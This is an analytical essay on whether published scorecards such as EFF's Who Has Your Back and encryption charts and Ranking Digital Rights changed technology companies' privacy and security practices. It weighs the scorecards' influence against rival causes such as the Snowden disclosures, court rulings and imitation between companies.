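# Do public scorecards make technology companies adopt security and transparency practices?

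## What a scorecard is, and what would show that it changed a company

A scorecard is a published comparison of named companies against stated criteria, made by a body the companies do not control. Since 2011 advocacy groups have used scorecards to rate technology companies on how they answer government requests for user data, how well they encrypt messages and how they treat users whose posts they remove. Since 2023 researchers and campaigners have rated AI developers in a similar way. Scorecard makers want companies to change their policies to score better. Establishing whether companies do so is harder than it looks, as Apple's case shows.

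On 30 April 2013 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, published the third edition of *Who Has Your Back*, its yearly scorecard on government requests for user data (Cardozo, Cohn and colleagues, 2013). That edition gave Apple one star out of six. The next edition gave Apple all six (EFF, 2014).

Apple had also received one star in 2011 and 2012 without changing its practices in response, though it may have disliked its 2013 score enough to try to improve it. About five weeks after the 2013 edition came out, newspapers began reporting on secret US surveillance programs that used data from large internet companies, including Apple. In January 2014 the US government relaxed its rules on what companies could publish about secret orders. By then, several of Apple's competitors had adopted the policies that earned EFF stars. EFF also changed its criteria in 2014.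 Apple's single star had been for belonging to Digital Due Process, a coalition that lobbied for stronger privacy law, and EFF replaced that criterion with public opposition to mass surveillance.

### How a scorecard is made

Making a scorecard starts with choosing criteria, each of which is one practice or disclosure to check for. EFF chose practices that at least one company was already following. By 2013 it had six criteria: requiring a warrant before handing over the content of messages, telling users about government requests, publishing a transparency report (regular figures on government demands for user data), publishing the company's guidelines for law enforcement, fighting for users in court, and supporting better privacy law in Congress. Choosing existing practices keeps the criteria realistic, but it also means that each practice had begun to spread before EFF scored it.

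Ranking Digital Rights (RDR), a project that rates large internet and telecom companies worldwide, started from international human rights standards instead. According to its *Phase 1 Case Study Research*, RDR drafted more than 100 questions in 2013 without consulting the companies, in order to set a high standard, and tested the questions in case studies before scoring any companies.

Researchers then collect public documents, mainly terms of service, privacy policies, transparency reports and guidelines for law enforcement. Ranking Digital Rights (2019) had 32 outside researchers in 17 countries read each company's policies in the language of the market where it operates.

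Companies see their results before the scorecard is published. EFF contacted each company, explained its findings and invited evidence of better policies. RDR told all 24 companies in its 2019 index that it would be rating them, later sent them their initial results, and raised a score only where a company could point to a public document that justified it. This step catches mistakes and gives a company a private warning and a deadline, which may affect its behaviour more than the published score does.

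The check does not catch everything. In 2013 EFF first gave the social network Myspace zero stars. A company representative then pointed to law enforcement guidelines and a court case that were already public, and EFF (2013) raised the score to three stars, although Myspace had done nothing new except answer EFF.

The makers publish their findings in a form that readers can take in at a glance. EFF awarded whole stars from 2013. RDR gives full, partial or no credit for each element of an indicator (its word for a criterion) and combines the results into an overall score. The makers then repeat the exercise, often with harder criteria. Ranking Digital Rights' *Theory and Strategy* (2015) argues that repetition should work because a poor performer has a reason to improve before the next edition and the indicators give it a list of concrete steps. Employees who already favour such steps also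 gain an argument for them. Some had told RDR's researchers that they needed empirical evidence to persuade senior officials.

When the criteria change between editions, scores from different years are not directly comparable. In 2012 EFF gave half a star for a transparency report and half a star for law enforcement guidelines. In 2013 it gave a full star for each, so a company that published both documents in both years would have gained a star without doing anything new. If the criteria get harder, a company can improve without its score rising.

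### The main scorecards

From 2011 to 2017, EFF used *Who Has Your Back* to rate companies on how they handled government data requests. It also published two scorecards on encryption, one in 2013 on how web companies protected their traffic and one in 2014 on messaging apps. Rebecca MacKinnon founded Ranking Digital Rights in 2013, and it published its first index in November 2015, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights*. The latest edition, released in June, covers 12 telecom companies (Ranking Digital Rights, 2026).

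In 2018, a group of advocacy organisations and academics issued the Santa Clara Principles, a standard for how platforms should report and explain the removal of content. The principles are not a scorecard. Companies publicly endorse them, but an endorsement does not show that a company follows them.

There are now two main scorecards for AI developers. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023 to score what developers disclose about their large models. In December 2024, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, launched the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades developers' safety practices.

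### Disclosure and practice

Disclosure is what a company says in public about its policies and actions. Practice is what it does, whether or not it says so. For some criteria the two are the same, as when a company does what the criterion requires by publishing a transparency report. For most criteria they differ. EFF's warrant criterion concerns what a company does when police ask for a customer's emails, but EFF could check only whether the company had said publicly that it would insist on a warrant. In the 2014 edition, EFF acknowledged that its criteria, being public and verifiable, "cannot and do not evaluate secret surveillance".

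A company can do more than it discloses. Yahoo fought a government demand for years in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, and could not discuss the case publicly until July 2013. No one relying on public documents could have given it credit before then. A company can also disclose more than outsiders can confirm. EFF based Apple's 2014 star for fighting in court on one sentence that Apple was about to add to its transparency report. In it, Apple said that it had challenged court orders in the past year but did not name a case.

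Small changes in wording can also change a score. In 2013 Google lost the half-star it had for telling users about government requests, because a new official policy promised notice only "when appropriate". Cardozo and colleagues had good reason to object to such a loose promise, but the score could not show whether Google notified fewer people.

It would be better to measure practice directly, and Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) tried. For its case studies in 2013 and 2014, its researchers asked companies for interviews. Many refused, including companies based in democracies where executives ran no risk by talking. Others agreed only to speak off the record, and several researchers believed that company representatives had lied to them. RDR concluded that a ranking based on interviews would mostly measure how comfortable companies were with talking to researchers. It rejected press coverage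 as a source because reporters write constantly about Google and Facebook but hardly ever about Akamai, which delivers web content for other companies. It considered technical tests of the services but limited its pilot study to published information, partly because it lacked resources.

Outside assessment is one way around the problem. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched the Global Network Initiative in 2008 with civil society groups, academics and investors. Its member companies agree to let independent assessors check whether they keep to its principles, but this covers only companies that choose to join. A scorecard can rate companies without their agreement, but it has to rely mostly on what they publish.

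Disclosure still has some value. EFF accepted a promise to notify users only if it appeared in some official and enforceable form, and users can hold a company to such a promise. But a higher score is evidence that a company changed what it says, and showing that its practices also changed requires separate proof.

### Rival explanations

A rival explanation is something other than the scorecard that could have caused the same change. For the 2014 ratings, the most important by far is the leak by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), who gave journalists classified documents that they began reporting on in June 2013. The *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014), by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, describes the two programs that came to light first. In one, the NSA collected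 Americans' phone records in bulk. In the other, the government collected the content of emails and calls of foreigners outside the United States. Part of the second program, PRISM, worked through internet companies. The government sent a company an identifier, such as an email address, and the company had to hand over the messages sent to or from it.

Apple was one of nine companies implicated in PRISM. On 16 June Apple (2013) denied giving any agency direct access to its servers and disclosed that it had received between 4,000 and 5,000 requests from US law enforcement in the six months to the end of May. The statement opens with the accusations about PRISM and does not mention EFF's scorecard. In November the company published its first regular transparency report, Apple's *Report on Government Information Requests* (2013), and EFF (2013) promptly announced a star for the next edition.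 Although EFF had reason to credit its own campaign for the year's improvements, it wrote in 2014 that they "were likely a reaction to the releases of the last year".

Court rulings might also explain why a company changed. In *United States v. Warshak*, a federal appeals court held in December 2010 that the government needs a warrant to obtain the content of emails from an internet provider. The ruling was binding in only part of the country, but it gave any company's lawyers a credible argument for demanding warrants everywhere. Many companies were already doing so when EFF first offered a star for it in 2013.

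New laws and regulations can change what a company is free to disclose. In January 2014, the U.S. government began letting companies publish more about the national security orders they received, though only in broad numerical bands (U.S. Department of Justice, *Joint Statement by Attorney General Eric Holder and Director of National Intelligence*, 2014). In June 2015, Congress gave companies a statutory right to report on such orders (U.S. Code, *Public reporting by persons subject to orders*, 2015). These changes help explain why transparency reports grew fuller. They explain less well why a company published its first one, since EFF's star did not depend on national security figures and other companies had earned it before the rules changed.

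Finally, companies copy one another. Google published the first transparency report, and Twitter (2012) said that its peers at Google had inspired the one it issued that July. EFF was already giving credit for such reports, so its scorecard may also have influenced Twitter.

These causes can also work alongside a scorecard. After June 2013 Apple had a strong motive to reassure its customers, and EFF's criteria were a ready-made list of ways to do it. If Apple used that list, both the scandal and the scorecard were causes, since the scandal led it to act and the scorecard influenced some of what it chose to do.

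### What would count as evidence

Rising scores are the weakest evidence that a scorecard changed a company, because they would be equally likely if Snowden's disclosures, the courts or a competitor had prompted the change. They can also reflect changes in the criteria, corrections like the one for Myspace, and changes in which companies are listed. EFF's list grew from 18 companies in 2013 to 26 in 2014.

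Changes that companies make just before a scorecard is published are stronger evidence of its influence, because a scandal or court ruling would coincide with the publication date only by chance. At an RDR workshop in April 2013, a participant who had worked on other corporate rankings recalled that several companies once telephoned to ask for a delay so that improvements they were about to make would count in that year's score. This is a single recollection about unnamed companies, but the requests are hard to explain except as a response to the ranking. The policies that Apple had drafted but not yet published when EFF scored it in 2014 may also have been a response to a scorecard. Such timing cannot show whether the scorecard caused a change or only sped up one that the company had already planned.

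Testimony from companies can help explain why they changed their practices, which dates alone cannot show. It is most useful when it is specific, as when an employee can say which policy changed after which draft score arrived. But a company may understate a scorecard's influence to credit its own principles, or overstate it to flatter a rater who will score it again next year. The scorecard's makers may be biased too, and their testimony is most credible when it goes against their interest, as EFF's remark about Snowden did.

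The strongest evidence comes from comparing rated companies with similar unrated ones, whose behaviour shows what the rated companies would probably have done anyway. Suppose that over a year rated companies adopted four new policies on average and similar unrated companies adopted three. The best estimate of the scorecard's effect is then one policy, because an industry-wide influence, such as a scandal, would have affected both groups. Such comparisons are difficult to arrange for technology companies because scorecards tend to rate the largest firms, which leaves few unrated ones of similar size. Unrated firms can also read the published criteria and adopt them, which would make the scorecard's effect look smaller than it was.

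## Pass-or-fail stars: EFF's Who Has Your Back reports, 2011 to 2017

EFF launched *Who Has Your Back* on 11 April 2011 as a petition to twelve large internet companies, with a chart showing how far each already met the petition's requests. Cardozo and colleagues called it "a race to the top", promised to update the chart whenever a company improved, and kept a log of the changes. In June they added Dropbox, a file-storage service, because users had voted for it. In September Apple and Dropbox each earned a first star by joining Digital Due Process, a lobbying coalition.

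Joining a coalition takes little effort, but it was a step EFF had asked for, and both companies took it within months of receiving no stars. Apple's move explains why counts of the companies with no stars in 2011 differ. At the launch, Adweek's *Does Your Favorite Social Network Have Your Back on Privacy?* named five companies at the bottom of the chart: Apple, Comcast, Myspace, Skype and Verizon. In 2014, EFF listed only the last four as having had no stars in 2011.

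### How EFF awarded the stars

EFF (2012) released the second edition on 31 May 2012 as a paper with a chart, and kept that format for later editions. Each criterion was worth one star, although EFF gave some half-stars until 2013. In the 2017 edition, Cardozo and colleagues gave three reasons for ignoring private assurances: a company cannot quietly drop a published policy, outsiders can examine its wording, and other companies can use it as a model.

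The six criteria of 2013 and 2014 covered warrants, notice to users, transparency reports, law enforcement guidelines, challenges in court and support for better privacy law. To earn the warrant star, a company had to insist on a warrant, which a judge grants only on probable cause. A company's promise to notify users could exclude cases where the law forbade notice. In 2014 EFF also allowed exceptions for narrow emergencies and for cases where notice would be futile, such as a hijacked account.

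EFF treated the court criterion as a bonus and did not count a missing star as a failing, because many companies had never had a case to fight and others were under orders not to discuss theirs.

By 2015 most companies met the older criteria, and Cardozo and colleagues made the test harder. They combined the warrant policy, the transparency report and the law enforcement guidelines into one star for "industry-accepted best practices", which required all three. They dropped the court star. To keep the notice star, a company now had to promise to tell users afterwards if an emergency or a gag order had prevented it from telling them beforehand. EFF had told companies about this change while drafting the 2014 edition, to give them a full year to prepare.

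The remaining three stars on the 2015 list were new. Companies earned one for disclosing how long they kept data such as deleted content, and another for publishing figures on government requests to remove content or close accounts. They earned the third for publicly opposing laws that would force companies to build "backdoors", or deliberate weaknesses, into their security.

EFF rated Airbnb, Lyft and Uber for the first time in 2016, then returned to the established companies in 2017. It kept the combined star and the notice star and added three more. The first required a company to bar its contractors from passing user data to the government outside the company's published rules. The second required it to ask a judge to review every indefinite gag order attached to a National Security Letter, an FBI demand for customer records that needs no court approval. The third required it to call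 for limits on surveillance under Section 702, the law behind PRISM. The 2018 and 2019 editions turned to content removal.

Pass-or-fail stars are easy to read, but they hide partial progress. In 2015 Amazon made no promise to notify users. By 2017 it promised to notify them before handing over content, but it did not commit to telling them after a gag order ended, and it still had no star. EFF also sometimes gave a star for loose wording. Apple's 2014 warrant star rested on a statement that any agency wanting content "must get a court order", but some court orders are easier to obtain than a warrant. By 2015 Apple's guidelines explicitly mentioned a search warrant.

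Companies could earn the star for data retention just by disclosing their practices. EFF said it would give the star even to a company that kept its users' data forever. The discussion site reddit earned it in 2015 while stating that it kept a complete log of private messages, even after both users had deleted their accounts.

### Results by edition

| Edition | Companies rated | Stars available | Companies with every star |
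|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| 2012 | 18 | 4 | 1 |
| 2013 | 18 | 6 | 2 |
| 2014 | 26 | 6 | 9 |
| 2015 | 24 | 5 | 9 |
| 2017 | 26 | 5 | 9 |

Sonic.net, a small Californian internet provider, was the first company with a full score, and Twitter joined it in 2013. Nine companies had full scores in 2014: Apple, CREDO Mobile, Dropbox, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Sonic.net, Twitter and Yahoo. Apple and Yahoo had each risen from one star to six in a year. Nine companies also had full scores in each of the 2015 and 2017 editions, but only CREDO, Dropbox and Sonic.net had one in all three. In 2015 a company could have a full score with four stars if one criterion did not apply to it. Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter fell short of a full score once EFF raised the standard.

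Some of the early scores reflected what EFF knew more than what the companies had done. Of the four companies with no stars in 2011, two had already fought a government demand in court, Comcast in 2003 and Myspace in 2007. EFF learned of Comcast's case in time for the 2012 edition, in which Cardozo and colleagues gave the company its first star for that challenge.

Facebook's score rose from 1 to 1.5, then to 3 and 6, but the rise from 1.5 to 3 came entirely from changes in the scoring. Facebook had earned a half-star in 2012 for publishing its law enforcement guidelines, and in 2013 EFF raised the value of those guidelines to a full star. EFF also introduced the warrant criterion that year, which Cardozo and colleagues explained was partly inspired by a rule Facebook already had. The rise from 3 to 6 reflected new steps by Facebook. In the year after the 2013 edition, it published its first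 transparency report, promised to notify users and stated that it had fought overbroad requests in court.

In 2015, 23 of the 24 companies earned the combined star. Only WhatsApp, which EFF was rating for the first time, failed. EFF had rated 21 of the 24 companies in 2014 as well. Fifteen of those 21 had a warrant policy, a transparency report and published guidelines in 2014, and all 21 had them a year later. The six that caught up were Adobe, Amazon, AT&T, Comcast, Snapchat and Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia. EFF had removed five companies from the list, partly because some had lost users. Three of the five had lacked at least one of the three policies in 2014, so the total of 23 out of 24 makes the industry look slightly better than it was.

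### Before and after Snowden

Twelve companies appeared in all four editions from 2011 to 2014, which makes it possible to compare how quickly they adopted each policy before and after Snowden's disclosures in June 2013. The table shows how many of the twelve met each criterion, excluding Google's half-star for notice in 2011 and 2012.

| Policy | April 2011 | May 2012 | April 2013 | May 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
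| Transparency report | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Promise to notify users | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Law enforcement guidelines | 1 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Warrant for content | not scored | not scored | 6 | 10 |

Three of the twelve published a first transparency report in the two years before the Snowden leaks, and six did so in the year after. The difference is larger for promises to notify users, which one company adopted in the two years before and five adopted in the year after. Among the wider group of 18 companies rated in both 2013 and 2014, the number with transparency reports also rose sharply, from 7 to 15, and the number with promises to notify users rose from 7 to 13.

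Law enforcement guidelines, unlike transparency reports and notice promises, were already becoming standard without the Snowden scandal. Six of the twelve companies gained credit for them before it, and four of the five that still lacked credit gained it afterwards. One plausible reason for the difference is that newspapers had accused the companies of giving the NSA free access to their users' data. Companies could respond to that accusation by publishing figures in a transparency report or by promising to notify users, but a manual for police officers would not have addressed it.

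EFF's explanation for the changes shifted over time. In 2014 it attributed that year's changes mainly to Snowden, and EFF attorney Kurt Opsahl told Vice that they reflected "the heightened public awareness of government surveillance". A year later, Cardozo and colleagues wrote of the same changes that "we're proud of the role our annual report played" in bringing them about. In 2017 they called the Snowden revelations "a major catalyst". The timing of the changes fits the 2014 and 2017 accounts better, but the 2015 account has some support because adoption was under way before the revelations began in June 2013.

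The 2014 edition also allows a rough comparison between the 18 companies that EFF had rated before and the eight it was rating for the first time. Across all six criteria, the previously rated companies averaged 4.7 stars and the newcomers averaged 4.1. More than half of that gap comes from the court star, which a company can earn only if it has had a case to fight. On the four criteria in the table, the averages were 3.4 and 3.3 out of four. If the three earlier editions had pushed companies to improve, the previously rated companies should have been well ahead.

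So being rated earlier seems to have made almost no difference by 2014, as we would expect if an industry-wide shock had affected every company. But the comparison is weak because EFF did not choose the newcomers at random. CREDO is a phone company known for its political activism, and Wickr sold secure messaging, so both would probably have scored well in any year. Snapchat, a more ordinary consumer company, earned one star.

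The newcomers may also have prepared for the rating. The edition came out in May 2014, and the links that Cardozo and colleagues gave for Wickr's transparency report and law enforcement guidelines are dated 9 and 12 May. Wikimedia's statement against mass surveillance is also dated 9 May. Either organization may have been updating an older document or acting for other reasons, but if they were responding to EFF, the newcomers were not a true comparison group.

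The telecom companies had still other reasons to act. AT&T, Comcast and Verizon all published their first transparency reports in time for the 2014 edition. CREDO, a much smaller competitor, had already published one, and EFF credited it with "paving the way". Shareholders were also pressing telecoms for such reports.

### The Warshak ruling

The 2010 *Warshak* ruling is relevant to only one of EFF's stars, the one for requiring a warrant, and EFF named the ruling as an inspiration for that criterion. When EFF introduced the star in 2013, 12 of the 18 companies on its list already had such a policy, counting Myspace after its score was corrected. The ruling is a much better explanation for those policies than the star, which did not exist when the companies adopted them.

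The ruling explains the later adopters less well. Lawyers at every company could cite it as soon as it came out, yet Apple, Verizon and Yahoo earned the star only in 2014, and AT&T, Comcast and Snapchat first met the requirement in 2015. Something else must have prompted them to act when they did. Both the new star and the Snowden disclosures arrived in the spring of 2013, so it is impossible to tell from the dates which mattered more.

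Some of these companies may have changed only what they said. Amazon also gained the warrant star in 2014, but for testimony that one of its vice presidents had given to Congress in 2010. Verizon earned its star for a policy published in its first transparency report, which also showed that it had received about 14,500 warrants for stored content in the previous year. Police were evidently bringing Verizon many warrants while EFF was giving it no stars, so the company may have been insisting on them long before it said so.

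### Evidence that companies responded to EFF

A few changes are hard to attribute to Snowden or the courts. In 2012 EFF gave Foursquare, a location-sharing app, no stars and publicly said it was disappointed. Eleven months later, before Snowden's leaks, Foursquare had four stars. It had joined Digital Due Process, adopted a warrant policy, promised to notify users and published its guidelines. Foursquare was a young company and might have adopted such policies anyway, but it did so soon after EFF had singled it out.

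Sonic.net and SpiderOak, an encrypted storage service, asked EFF to include them in 2012. SpiderOak published its transparency reports on 7 May 2012 and 4 April 2013, each time less than four weeks before a new edition of EFF's report. EFF probably influenced when SpiderOak published, and may have influenced whether it published at all. But SpiderOak sold itself on privacy and volunteered to be rated, so we can infer little from its behavior about how reluctant companies behave.

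The strongest evidence comes from the notice star, which EFF made harder to earn in 2015. Companies now had to promise to tell users about a data request after a gag order expires, a narrow legal detail that few members of the public would have thought to demand after Snowden. EFF asked for it specifically and gave companies a year to comply. Of the 21 companies rated in both years, 16 had the notice star in 2014, and 14 of them met the new standard.

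The quotations in the two editions show how their policies changed. For 12 of the 14 companies, the passage EFF quoted in 2015 promises later notice, a promise that does not appear in the passage it quoted in 2014. EFF may have left such a promise out of some of its earlier quotations, but it cannot have done so for Facebook. In the unbroken 2014 quotation, Facebook's instructions for police come immediately after its list of exceptions. In 2015, a new sentence beginning "We will provide delayed notice" stood between them.

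Even Twitter, which failed the test, had moved towards meeting it by adding that it "may also provide post-notice". No rival explanation accounts for so many companies adopting the same detail within a year, although some may have been copying each other. EFF has a stronger claim to have caused this change than any other in the seven years of reports.

Companies also borrowed policy wording from one another. In 2012 and 2013, EFF quoted LinkedIn's notice policy as a good example. One sentence in it tells police what to do if they believe that notifying a user would endanger an investigation. By 2014, Foursquare and Facebook had sentences that began with the same 19 words. The shared wording does not prove that they got it from EFF, since their lawyers could have found LinkedIn's policy themselves. But EFF had made copying easier by collecting the best examples in one place and showing that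 it would reward them.

Something similar happened with the court star. EFF reported in 2014 that some companies had "agreed to publicly acknowledge" their secret legal challenges in general terms. CREDO's acknowledgement closely resembles one that Apple published soon afterwards. Both companies said that they challenged a demand if there was "any question about the legitimacy or scope" of it, and that they had "done so". These were new disclosures about earlier court fights, and EFF's criterion is the obvious reason for them.

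Amazon is the most striking individual case. EFF criticised it in 2012, 2013 and 2014 for publishing neither a transparency report nor law enforcement guidelines. While its competitors reacted to the Snowden disclosures, Amazon "stayed largely silent", in EFF's words. It published its first transparency report in June 2015, days before that year's Who Has Your Back report, and by then it had also published guidelines and a statement against weakening encryption. Cardozo and colleagues called the year "a turning point for the company".

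Snowden's first disclosures do not explain Amazon's timing well, because they had come two years earlier. Competition explains it better, because by 2014 almost every large internet company had a transparency report and Amazon's lack of one was becoming conspicuous. The approaching scorecard probably affected at least the date. It is impossible to say whether Amazon would have published in 2016 without the scorecard.

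### Companies that did not respond

Google and Twitter are the most important counterexamples. Both had full scores in 2014, and both lost the notice star in 2015 because they would not commit to telling users after a gag order or an emergency had ended. EFF had given companies a year to adopt this policy because it expected large ones to need "significant engineering and workflow changes". Microsoft and Facebook adopted it in that time, so size alone does not explain the refusals. Twitter's refusal is the more surprising because its fight to tell users about government demands in the WikiLeaks investigation had partly inspired EFF to start the reports.

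WhatsApp also had a year's warning before its first rating. It earned one star, for a letter that its parent company, Facebook, had signed on its behalf, and met none of the other criteria. This is some evidence that Facebook did not simply extend its policies to everything it owned to please EFF. By 2017 WhatsApp had a transparency report, guidelines and a warrant policy, but it was still among the weaker companies.

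Large telecom companies met the basic standard and then stopped. Verizon had no stars in 2013, and AT&T had one, for belonging to Digital Due Process. By 2015 both had a warrant policy, a transparency report and published guidelines. But in 2017 AT&T, Comcast, T-Mobile and Verizon had the four lowest scores. Cardozo and colleagues attributed these scores to an industry that put government requests ahead of its users' privacy. CREDO and Sonic.net again earned every star, so phone and internet providers could meet the criteria, but both were small companies that competed partly on privacy. AT&T customers who wanted to be notified of government requests would often have had few other providers to choose from, so a low score put little of its business at risk.

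The 2017 results suggest that EFF had most success with policies that were already common or easy to adopt. All 26 companies met the combined criterion, and 21 had called for reform of Section 702, most of them by signing the same letter. Sixteen promised the stronger form of notice. Only 12 had committed to asking for judicial review of every gag order on a National Security Letter, and Facebook, Google and Twitter were not among them. But that was the criterion's first year, and EFF published no later results to show whether more companies would have made the commitment.

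### What published policies left out

A company could earn a star while disclosing less than it seemed to. Facebook received credit for its transparency report in 2014. EFF then learned through a public-records request that Facebook had handled 74 requests that year from California prison officials to suspend inmates' profiles, none of which appeared in the company's transparency report. EFF created its 2015 star for content removal in response to Facebook's dealings with prisons, and Facebook did not earn it. EFF found the omissions only because prisons, unlike companies, have to answer public-records requests.

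National security demands leave no such trail, as Yahoo's history shows. Yahoo began fighting a case in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 2007, and when it lost, it appealed to a higher secret court. This case earned it no star until 2014. The earlier editions gave Yahoo the court star every year, but for a shorter, public case in which it resisted a demand for a user's email. Cardozo and colleagues mistakenly wrote in 2014 that Yahoo had gone without a star for years because it could not talk about the secret case.

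Yahoo then kept its full score in June 2015. It had promised to disclose the content of messages only with a search warrant or the user's consent, and it had publicly opposed any requirement to weaken its encryption. In October 2016 Reuters reported, citing former employees, that Yahoo had secretly built software in 2015 to search all its users' incoming email for information specified by US intelligence officials. According to Reuters, Yahoo's security team discovered the program in May 2015, the month before EFF published its scores. Yahoo called the Reuters article misleading and said the scanning it described did not exist on its systems.

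Even if Reuters was right, EFF had applied its criteria correctly, because Yahoo had published everything they required. None of the five stars depended on how a company responded to a classified order, and a company bound to secrecy could not have told EFF about such an order. The same secrecy had earlier concealed Yahoo's resistance, so the stars could understate as well as overstate what a company did for its users.

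## Scoring encryption: EFF's web and messaging scorecards

Outsiders can test much of a company's encryption, so it should be easier to score than policies on government requests, which can involve secret orders like the one Yahoo received. Anyone with a web browser, for example, can see whether a site encrypts its connections. EFF published its first encryption scorecard, *Encrypt the Web*, in November 2013, and large companies made real improvements in the following months. It published a second, the *Secure Messaging Scorecard*, a year later, but then withdrew it and warned people not to rely on it.

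### Five practices, one of them invisible

For *Encrypt the Web*, EFF (2013) surveyed the 18 companies on that year's *Who Has Your Back* list about five practices:

- HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a user's browser and a website.
- HSTS (HTTP Strict Transport Security) is an instruction from a website telling the browser to use only encrypted connections to it in future.
- Forward secrecy means using temporary keys, so that someone who later steals a company's main key cannot decrypt traffic recorded earlier.
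- STARTTLS encrypts email as it passes from one provider's server to another's, as long as both servers support it.
- Encrypting the links between data centers protects users' data while a company moves it between its own buildings.

An outsider can test the first four by connecting to a company's servers and examining the response. The fifth concerns private cables, so EFF had to ask the companies. In October 2013, newspapers had used Snowden's documents to report that the NSA was tapping the cables between data centers at Google and Yahoo under a program called MUSCULAR. EFF's Kurt Opsahl told Threatpost that learning about those links was one purpose of the survey.

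Six companies (Dropbox, Google, Sonic.net, SpiderOak, Twitter and Yahoo) said that they encrypted the links between their data centers. Microsoft said that it did not, and EFF could not find out about the other 11. A year later, EFF still listed eight companies as undetermined.

Dropbox, Google, Sonic.net and SpiderOak earned all five marks in the first version. AT&T, Comcast and Verizon earned none, and Amazon, Apple and Tumblr had one between them, for Apple's use of HTTPS on iCloud. EFF then revised the chart as companies sent it news. EFF kept a dated log, and these are the main changes in it:

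| Date | What EFF recorded |
|---|---|
| 20 November 2013 | Facebook was working on STARTTLS and data-center links. Tumblr planned HTTPS by the end of the year and HSTS in 2014. |
| 5 December 2013 | Microsoft planned forward secrecy and encrypted data-center links by the end of 2014. |
| 16 December 2013 | Microsoft also planned HSTS and STARTTLS. |
| 13 March 2014 | Twitter had introduced STARTTLS. Tumblr offered HTTPS as an option. |
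| 2 April 2014 | Yahoo had announced improvements that completed its score. |
| 2 July 2014 | Microsoft had brought STARTTLS to Outlook.com. |
| 4 November 2014 | Facebook had finished introducing HSTS. |

By April 2014 eight companies had full scores, but EFF gave the same credit for a concrete plan as for a finished feature. Four of Microsoft's five marks were then for work that was planned or in progress. Tumblr's first plan also slipped, and in March 2014 the company was still months away from making HTTPS the default. The announcements of November and December 2013 are therefore evidence of disclosure. Facebook could hardly have organised such work in the few days after publication, and its update may have been a late answer to the survey.

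### Did the scorecard spread email encryption?

By June 2014, Yahoo, Twitter, LinkedIn and Facebook had all deployed STARTTLS after the scorecard came out, and Microsoft was doing so. EFF (2014) believed that "most or all of these companies" had acted in response to the report, an unusually strong claim for its own influence.

The obvious rival explanation is the news of MUSCULAR, the NSA program that copied data straight from fiber-optic cables. The news came only weeks before the scorecard and gave every large internet company a reason to encrypt the data it sent over such cables. It also prompted one of EFF's criteria, so the companies and EFF were partly responding to the same event. EFF offered no testimony from the companies that would separate the scorecard's effect from that of the news.

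Still, MUSCULAR explains some of the changes better than others. The direct remedy for tapped links between data centers is to encrypt those links, and Microsoft's first announcement focused on that and on forward secrecy. STARTTLS instead protects email sent from one company to another. Microsoft told EFF about its plans for STARTTLS and HSTS 11 days after that first announcement, which suggests it was working through the rest of a list. Twitter's case is similar. STARTTLS was the only mark it lacked, and it mattered less to Twitter than to an email provider because Twitter mainly sends notifications. EFF probably helped put STARTTLS on these companies' agendas, but the evidence doesn't support "most or all," because the NSA had just given them a strong motive.

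Whatever the cause, the companies acted on their plans. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, in *Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM* (2015), examined Gmail's connection records from January 2014 to April 2015. The share of incoming mail that arrived encrypted rose from 33% to 60%, and the share of outgoing mail that Gmail could encrypt rose from 52% to 80%. Much of the outgoing increase came between 10 and 30 May 2014, when the share jumped from 47% to 71%, probably because Yahoo and Microsoft's Outlook had turned on STARTTLS. Facebook saw a similar rise in the share of its notification emails that were encrypted, from 58% in May to 95% by August.

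These figures measure actual practice, which almost nothing in *Who Has Your Back* could measure. They also show why rating a few large companies can be worthwhile. STARTTLS works only when both ends support it, so two big email providers could protect a large share of the mail that everyone else exchanged with them.

The Gmail study also comes close to providing a comparison group. In April 2015, Durumeric and colleagues tested the mail servers of about 792,000 of the million most popular websites, nearly all of which EFF had never rated. About 82% supported STARTTLS. But the servers were tested only once, so the result cannot show whether the unrated sites had adopted STARTTLS more slowly than the rated companies. A quarter of the sites also used outside mail providers such as Gmail, and so got encryption without choosing it themselves.

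### A disputed mark for Google

EFF compiled the chart from survey answers, published reports and its own tests, but did not show which sources supported each mark. *Debunking Google's HSTS claims*, a blog post of November 2013, showed the risk of this omission. In it, a programmer who had worked on EFF's browser extension HTTPS Everywhere and later joined EFF's staff tested Google's HSTS mark to find out whether EFF had checked the companies' answers.

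Using little more than a browser, the programmer requested Google's search page over an unencrypted connection in Firefox. The request went through, exposing the search terms and some cookies to anyone monitoring the connection. The encrypted page that followed did not include an HSTS instruction. Of several other Google sites, only the login page sent one. Google relied instead on a list of HTTPS-only sites built into browsers, which protected its users in Chrome but not in Firefox.

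EFF added a note about these limits two days after its first update, but left Google's mark and full score in place. In December it corrected the note, which had wrongly blamed a bug in Firefox. Firefox was deliberately ignoring listed sites that did not send their own long-lasting HSTS instruction. The blogger also withdrew a claim about Chrome after learning that the test had used a year-old version.

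People found all these errors within about a month because anyone could repeat the tests. There was no such test for the six companies' claims that they encrypted the links between their data centers.

### Automatic trackers for government and news sites

Later projects dropped the survey and scanned websites automatically. EFF (2017) described Pulse, which the US General Services Administration ran to track HTTPS on federal websites, and Secure the News, which the Freedom of the Press Foundation launched in December 2016 to grade news sites. Both used the same free scanning software, so a site could improve its result only by changing its settings.

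About 70% of federal domains supported HTTPS, against about 33% of the million most popular websites. EFF credited "metrics" for the progress of both government and news sites. But the White House budget office had also issued a standard in 2015 requiring HTTPS on all federal sites, and Pulse existed to track compliance with it.

Changes that affected every website don't explain why federal sites were so far ahead. EFF (2014) listed several from that year: Google had begun to favour encrypted sites in its search results, the network company CloudFlare had started offering HTTPS free of charge, and EFF and four partners had announced a free certificate service, Let's Encrypt. The rule is the most likely reason for the federal sites' lead, and Pulse may have made it work better by exposing the agencies that were behind. Because the rule and the tracker covered the same sites, we cannot tell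 from the 70% figure what a tracker achieves by itself.

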